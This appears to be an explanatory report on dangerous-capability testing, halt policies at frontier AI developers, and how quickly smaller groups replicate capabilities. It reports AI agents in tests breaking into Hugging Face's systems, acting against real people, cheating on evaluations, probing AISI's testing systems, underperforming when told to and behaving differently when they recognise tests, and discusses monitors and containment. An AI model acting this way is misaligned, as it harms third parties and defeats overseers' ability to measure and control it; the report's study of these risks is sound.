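# What to do when dangerous-capability tests halt frontier AI development and smaller groups can follow

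## What it means for an evaluation to halt development

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. Many of the companies that build the most capable models have published policies that require them to stop some part of their work after a bad enough result, until they have protections in place. This stop, or halt, may cover a model's release, its use by the company's own staff, its further training, or research towards its successors. But a halt binds only the company that makes it, and other groups may be working towards the same ability at lower cost.

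### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They all build models in broadly the same way. The developer takes a very large neural network and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until the network predicts text well. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, known as training compute. Further training then makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. The finished model is stored as a file of weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run once they have a copy.

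A company's staff usually use a new model before outsiders can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Most frontier developers sell access through their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban accounts. Some instead release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify.

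An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In the summer of 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

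### What the tests measure

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, begins with the least demanding test, which compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, testing can stop there. Otherwise, testers can ask experts which missing skill holds attackers back and check whether the model supplies it. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack from end to end.

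In a biological test of this last kind, novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps in making a weapon, some with access to the model and some without. Comparing the two groups' success rates shows how much the model adds to a person's own abilities, which a quiz on biology would not measure.

For cyberattack, the most complete recent example is OpenAI's testing of its model Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, where it built a chain of attacks that ran commands on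 the host computer.

Tests of automated AI research measure whether a model can do the work of the people who build models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a benchmark called RE-Bench around tasks that would take a researcher from a leading laboratory about eight hours. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), reported in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that the models of the time did roughly as well as humans did in their first two hours. More recently, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could perform some tasks that take skilled researchers several days.

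In all three fields, testers try to find the most a model could do for someone who wants to misuse it. They test versions that rarely refuse and give them good tools, because a thief or a clever user could do the same. Even then, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A success is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one.

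### Thresholds and if-then policies

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government should act. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds in each of three fields. It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Field | High threshold | Critical threshold |
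|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment attached, makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
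| AI self-improvement | The model is worth a strong mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months |

When a model reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. When a model reaches the Critical level in any field, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

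Companies set these thresholds at different levels. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one of the two ways to cross the threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress that the company can plausibly attribute to automation. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one. If developers in an ordinary year use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, the year's effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at twice that rate would yield 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up over 2024. Because the baselines differ, the two figures are hard to compare directly, and one company's models could cross its threshold while a rival with equally capable models saw no reason to act.

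The underlying design is the if-then commitment, under which a developer must have a particular protection in place if a particular ability appears, and must stop work if that protection is not ready. Painter sees a political advantage in this, since people who think dangerous abilities are far off or imaginary can agree to a commitment they expect never to be triggered. He also sees a practical advantage, since managers hire people to work on security once they realise that missing security could delay the next model.

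Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for withholding a model from release, and eight give conditions for halting development. What a company must stop often depends on which protection it lacks. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts release if it lacks safeguards against misuse, but pauses further development if it cannot secure the model's weights. The reasoning is that an unreleased model poses little danger of misuse unless someone steals it.

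Legislators have adopted parts of the scheme. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

### When the protections do not exist

An if-then policy works best when everyone knows roughly how to build the required protection, as was the case with Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal activities that used the model without stricter controls and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Engineers isolated the training environments, extended monitoring, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often.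 In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. It made Astra generally available on September 3, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026) and less than four weeks after the announcement.

A harder situation arises when a model has crossed a threshold, the protections are missing, and no one can say when they will exist. The companies' policies suggest that this could happen. Under OpenAI's Critical rows, the halt lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so in 2025 it had a rule for stopping but no finished standard for resuming. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet describe in much detail the protections future models will need. Painter, discussing models able to automate AI research, said that the necessary arguments about their alignment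 (whether they reliably do what people intend) might not be technically possible at the time. Network isolation can be scheduled, but showing that a model has no dangerous goals, when it may be able to recognise a test, is an open research problem.

The same uncertainty now arises earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. If a regulator strictly enforced that standard today, a developer might have to stop before anyone knew how to write a document that met it.

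### Why a halt by the leader does not settle the matter

Rivals have no duty to stop when the leading developer does. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra. Meanwhile, Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

Even if every frontier developer halted, others could still reach the same capability. Methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and just knowing that something is possible helps others decide where to look. Chips get cheaper, and algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of training compute yields) keeps rising. A trailing developer, one that reaches an ability after the frontier developers do, can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Someone may also steal a model's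 weights or publish them. If the halt comes before the model is released, outsiders can't train on its answers or download its weights, but they could still steal the weights or discover the methods independently.

The size of a group's training runs is a poor guide to what it can do, because some gains need no new training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can let an existing model calculate for longer on each problem, or wrap it in software that gives it tools and coordinates several copies. Using a technique of the first kind, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched the benchmark scores of the reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. Once a good design for wrapper software is known, it spreads freely. But benchmark scores don't show that a small model could repeat Astra's attack on the browser, and Goemans and colleagues accept that extra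 calculation makes up for less training only within limits.

Lehane accepts that such capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development and the cautious developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company has therefore dropped its earlier promise to meet its own safety standard whatever its rivals do. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected when it judges whether a release is acceptable, because its own release would then add little risk.

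Followers can weaken the case for a halt by catching up. Painter describes an early proposal for this situation, an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it thought the danger was already intolerable and that stopping would be worse than continuing. The developer would have to tell the authorities this and press for state intervention. A company with a product to sell has an interest in deciding that the clause applies. The strength of the argument for continuing depends on who is following and how closely.

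### Three kinds of follower

A well-funded rival, such as another frontier developer or a government-backed company, has its own chips, researchers and data, and can develop the dangerous capability without copying anything. Such rivals are few and easy to identify, so a government can regulate them or negotiate over them. They also have the money to build protections if they choose to.

A small laboratory has to economise, so it may rent computing power, start from an open-weight model, or distil a stronger one. Painter says that some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean taking all 30 people off research. Safeguards also need computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A small laboratory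 might therefore have the resources to develop a dangerous capability but not to add the safeguards that a larger company would.

A person who downloads someone else's model does little or no development. Once another group publishes the weights or a thief leaks them, this follower needs only hardware to run them. The original developer cannot monitor the downloader's use or cut it off with an account ban, and further training can remove the model's refusals. The publisher also cannot recall the copies. Whether a downloader gets a dangerous ability therefore depends on what whoever first holds weights with that ability decides to do.

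### Three durations

The time to fix the risk runs from the start of the halt until the developer can show that its protections are adequate. This took weeks with Astra, but it has no known upper limit in the harder situation.

The replication lag is the time between a frontier developer reaching a capability and another group reaching it. The lag differs for each group. For a group that downloads models instead of training them, it includes the wait for someone to publish a model with the capability. The lag starts when the frontier developer's model acquires the capability, so if the developer's tests detect it late, part of the lag has already passed when the halt begins.

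The time to prepare defences is how long society needs to get ready so that the ability could spread without causing severe harm. For cyberattack, preparing means finding and repairing flaws in important software; for biology, it might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane uses his colleague Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders before powerful attack tools become widespread. That window may be shorter than the time defenders need to prepare.

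If the leader has a fix before the first follower catches up, it can resume development while still ahead. But the fix protects only the leader's own model. A monitor on OpenAI's servers has no effect on a copy of another model on a stranger's computer, so the world's safety still depends on whether defences are ready before the replication lag ends. If followers catch up before the fix is ready, the halt's only benefit will be whatever defenders managed to do in the meantime.

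The choice of what to halt can lengthen these durations. Safety researchers need to run the model they are trying to make safe, and when OpenAI moved its paused Astra work into more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment work first. Defenders may need the model as well. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. A complete halt would have kept those functions from the people repairing the software.

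## Judging whether a test result justifies a halt

A halt costs money and delays useful research, so a decision-maker should look closely at a test result before acting on it. A high score may come from a task that is easier than a real attack. Low scores need as much scrutiny, because the testers may have stopped too early.

### The model's full ability

Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, takes more than removing refusals and supplying good tools. Testers can also let the model calculate for longer and try again after a failure. A decision-maker should ask how much of this they did, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, a test of twenty attempts has about a 12% chance of missing the ability altogether, while an attacker who can try fifty times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

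A test also can't show the limit of a model's ability if the model does too well on it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Developers can't use a saturated test to rule out dangerous capabilities, although saturation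 alone doesn't show that a model has them.

Models can lower their own test scores by deliberately underperforming, or raise them by cheating. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). As of December 2025, models could underperform on purpose when told to, but AISI had no evidence that they did so unprompted. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests, and warns that its monitor may have missed other attempts. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Someone should therefore read the record of a run before treating its high score as grounds for a halt. If the model cheated, the score overstates the skill being tested, though the cheating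 itself may be more worrying.

Giving a model everything an attacker would have makes a test more realistic, but also more dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an OpenAI test, and AISI had a similar incident. It gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These precautions make sense, but a model tested with restricted internet access may do worse than it would for an attacker without those limits.

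### A real path to harm

Every test task stands in for something else, so a decision-maker should ask what steps lead from the model's answer to the injury or damage, which of them the task resembles, and who would have to complete the others. Test tasks usually have a clear goal and a quick way to check success, while real projects often have neither. METR saw Mythos 5 succeed at some tasks, but also saw it misread nuanced instructions in difficult ones and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research problem. Judged only by its score on the software tasks, it would have looked like a better researcher than it was.

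A test can also look for a late stage of a danger and miss an earlier one. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

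### What the model adds

The added risk from a model is the difference between what an attacker could do with it and without it. Researchers measure this difference in uplift trials, such as the biological tests with novices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as one reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

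How much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill and what other tools they can use. A model that explains basic laboratory technique could help a novice a great deal and a government weapons programme not at all. The same model may offer much more help than a search engine but very little more than the best open-weight model already available. The comparison with the open-weight model is the right one for judging whether a halt would prevent harm now, because attackers who can't get the new model will use the open-weight one.

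But developers who use that comparison repeatedly can miss a large total increase in risk. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10% more successful than the release before, the ten together make them about 2.6 times as successful, even though no single release looked alarming. A decision-maker should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in a particular year.

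### Results before and after safeguards

Testers should report what the model can do with and without its safeguards. The result with safeguards is the better guide to harm from users when the company releases the model through its own servers. The result without them matters more when the company is deciding whether to publish the weights, or whether to train a stronger model that someone might steal, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

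If a company reports only test results with safeguards on, an outsider can't tell a weak model from a strong one behind a good filter. The difference matters as soon as the filter fails, and a good test result is little reassurance if the same safeguards aren't running when customers use the model. The commentary on Anthropic's August report notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

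### The cost of each error

A decision-maker can halt over a false alarm or continue despite a real danger. Making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. The following example illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 models reach this stage of testing and 200 of them have the dangerous ability. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones.

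| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Cleared | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

A halt costs $10 billion, whether or not the model is dangerous. Continuing with a dangerous model causes $100 billion of harm on average, and a halt would prevent only 30% of that harm because other groups will eventually reach the same ability. A flagged model has a 69% chance of being dangerous, so a halt prevents 0.69 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or about $21 billion, of expected harm, which is more than it costs. For a cleared model, a halt prevents less than $1 billion of expected harm, so work should continue.

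If followers were so close that a halt prevented only 10% of the harm, halting a flagged model would prevent about $7 billion in harm, and the same test result would no longer justify the cost of a halt.

With the original 30% but $1 trillion of harm from a dangerous model, halting a cleared model prevents about $8 billion of expected harm, still slightly less than the halt costs. But if poor elicitation caused the testers to miss half of the dangerous models, 100 of the 820 cleared models would be dangerous, and halting a cleared model would prevent about $37 billion of expected harm. When the potential harm is this large, a reassuring result from a weak test may not be enough to justify continuing.

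The arithmetic leaves out the option of stopping briefly, running the test again with better tools and then deciding. This greatly reduces the harm from a false alarm, perhaps to a few weeks' delay, whereas nobody can recall weights that a thief has copied. But a developer can do this only so often, because staff and officials who have sat through several false alarms will be slower to believe the next one.

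### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how difficult these judgements are in practice. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument makes eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that protections would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, whereas its previous report had called it "very low".

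METR published its assessment of this argument on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

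METR's verdict supports continuing with the models it covers but gives little reassurance about their successors. The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is harder to make for each more capable model, and the reviewers found the remaining arguments, about safeguards and alignment, unconvincing. The margin may already be thin in automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

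In Anthropic's defence, a thin report doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the company may hold better evidence than it wrote down. METR had far more access for its November work than for its October review, but that did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

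### When a risk cannot be resolved soon

A developer can expect to resolve a risk soon if its engineers know what to build and have a test that would show whether it works. AISI was in this position after its own incident, which it reported in August. It committed to three specific changes and resumed most of its testing by October. If either the method or the test is missing, nobody can honestly give a date for the fix. How quickly a fix is needed depends on the replication lag, so a year may be quick enough for one capability and far too slow for another.

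Misalignment currently fails the second condition, because a good result on an alignment test has more than one explanation. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026, METR (2026) warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would weaken the results. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that developers may also have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

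A developer that can't be sure of a model's aims can still monitor what it does, which could make up for some of this uncertainty. Usually a second AI model reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are declining faster than they expected. A developer that halts in the hope of better monitoring may therefore find its next model harder to monitor.

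### Why a high-assurance safety case is hard to make

A high-assurance safety case, the strictest kind, has to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and do so clearly enough for an outside expert to check. For a highly capable model, the case would have to cover misalignment, theft of the weights by a foreign government, and misuse by the company's own staff.

Suppose an assessor has studied every available test and still thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims. If society will accept only a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from this source, the developer must show that its monitoring and containment would stop such a model at least nine times out of ten. The developer can't test this directly without a model that is really trying to escape control. It can deliberately train a model to behave badly, but that model may be easier to catch than one that really has hidden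 aims.

Anthropic's August report claims weaker protection than that. It describes catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so its argument depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. That may well be true, but a developer can have good reason to believe that its model is probably safe and still lack the evidence for a high-assurance case. If a regulator demanded such a case, a halt could last for years over a harmless model. Accepting "probably safe" instead would mean accepting a risk that nobody knows how to measure well.

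### Who should decide

The company knows the most about its model and can act fastest. OpenAI did not need permission to pause work on Astra. But a company pays nearly all the cost of a halt and bears only part of the harm from continuing. In the first worked example, halting work on a flagged model prevented $21 billion of harm and cost $10 billion. A company that expected to bear a fifth of that harm would count only about $4 billion of benefit from halting, so it would continue.

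An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's, can correct some of this bias. Outside evaluators previously had much less access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on general background, had ten business days of access for its own tests, and let the company edit its summary. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

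The critic SE Gyges thinks this is nowhere near enough. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most damaging, because it would hold even if METR were larger and had no such ties. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR can report a danger but can't order anyone to stop.

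Cotra recommends publishing the evidence so that other scientists can check both the company and its evaluator. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it could speed up other AI developers. The redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, but its reason is still a serious one, since a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research could help followers catch up.

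A government body could read that evidence in confidence and compare several companies at once. METR piloted such a comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the pilot depended on the companies' willingness to take part. Officials may be slower and less expert than a company, and may face political pressure to favour a national champion. AISI's work suggests that a government can at least build the technical skill.

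The company should be free to start a halt without waiting for anyone. But where the law lets a government body block a model, that body should decide whether the company may continue past a crossed threshold, because the public carries most of the risk. An embedded evaluator would help most with both decisions if it could take its unredacted findings to that body without the company's consent.

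## Estimating how soon smaller groups can follow

How much harm a halt prevents depends heavily on the replication lag, the time smaller groups take to follow. A decision-maker can estimate the lag by calculating when a smaller group will be able to afford the training, or by checking how long past followers took. The calculation usually gives a lag of years, but recent followers have taken months.

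### Why large developers usually meet a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how AI abilities spread. It starts from two reasons why training gets cheaper. Chips deliver more calculation per dollar, doubling about every two years for the processors used in machine learning, and better methods need less calculation for the same result. Together, these trends cut the cost of training one image classifier from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

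In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, a developer that invests *i* dollars gets a compute budget *f_h(i)*, and its methods turn that budget into a model with performance *f_a(f_h(i))*. Both functions rise over time. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more groups can afford it, which the researchers call the access effect. A fixed investment also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect.

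In one illustration, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget, and at first none of them can train a model with some ability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer gets there first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to abilities that the others can't reach. The biggest spenders therefore usually reach each new dangerous ability first.

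Frontier developers do not always discover a dangerous ability before smaller groups can get it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small group could build a specialised biological tool like this even if no frontier developer had ever had the same ability. A large developer may also train a model with a dangerous ability and fail to notice it until after release.

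Pilz and colleagues start with a basic model in which budgets stay constant, everyone gets efficiency gains at the same time, and each group can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax all three assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending faster than other groups and now keep many of their best methods secret, which lengthens the lag, but published or stolen weights can cut it to almost nothing.

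### A formula for the lag

A rough formula for the lag follows from the access effect. Suppose the leader used an amount of compute C to train the first model with a dangerous ability. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, the same ability needs C/g after one year and C/gᵗ after t years. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can train such a model once C/gᵗ has fallen to C/R, which happens when gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

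**lag = ln R / ln g**

If g = 3, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) needs ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Each further tenfold cut in the follower's compute adds about 2.1 years, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about 4.2 years.

R compares two training runs, which may differ much less in size than the two companies do. A large developer uses much of its computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so a smaller rival that concentrates on one model can come closer than its total budget suggests.

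The leader's later growth doesn't enter the formula. If the leader then trains a model ten times as large, its lead grows, but the follower still reaches the original ability on the same date. If the follower's own compute grows by a factor of h a year, however, the lag falls to ln R / ln(gh). With g and h both equal to 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the original ability in about one year instead of two.

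### How fast efficiency is improving

Until recently, a common estimate of g was about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources for it. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3. But *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, not of training them, so these figures agree less than they appear to.

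More recent estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimates he collected for the main stage of training ranged from about 1.1 to 300, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to follow one ability over many years. The estimates also largely miss improvements in the later stages of training, such as those that teach models to reason.

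*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the recent estimates and the one closest to a follower's situation. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a particular score falls over time. For each score, it fits a trend through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. It finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 60 a year, or halves every two months. This result depends on uncertain estimates of training compute and on the author's subjective weighting of the different scores.

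The formula gives very different lags for these values of g:

| Follower's training compute | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A third of the leader's | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |

The lag for a follower with a tenth of the compute ranges from seven months to more than three years across Ho's 80% interval. The formula alone therefore can't show whether a halt would provide enough time.

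The formula may also underestimate how long the smallest groups will take to catch up. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If other improvements behave the same way, a group with little compute gains less from a new method than the leader did. But these experiments were tiny by modern standards, and Ho cautions against relying too much on one paper.

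### Measured lags in cyberattack

Researchers can measure a lag directly by finding the earlier frontier model that performed about as well as a follower's model and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 (from Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 were for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro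 was comparable to a model from five months earlier.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of another seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

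AISI estimated from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models that appeared between January and September 2025. It treats the network test as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because AISI has fewer networks to test on. A model may also stall on a network because it is bad at long projects, even if it has the necessary hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

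The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on other benchmarks and reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so models can be compared on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. In cyberattack, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. Across all of CAISI's subjects, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a gap of six months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the score that the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

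Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. In July, AISI warned that the lag it had measured between closed and open models did not predict how soon open models would match those advances. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, gives a partial answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after that release, and AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

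Kimi matches Mythos 5 only approximately. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Ten attempts are too few to measure a small difference between the models, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

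None of these networks had human defenders. The measurements therefore show when followers match a leader's test scores, which may be long before they can break into a well-defended company.

### Lags in general ability

Open-weight models are often closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that places models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as well. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

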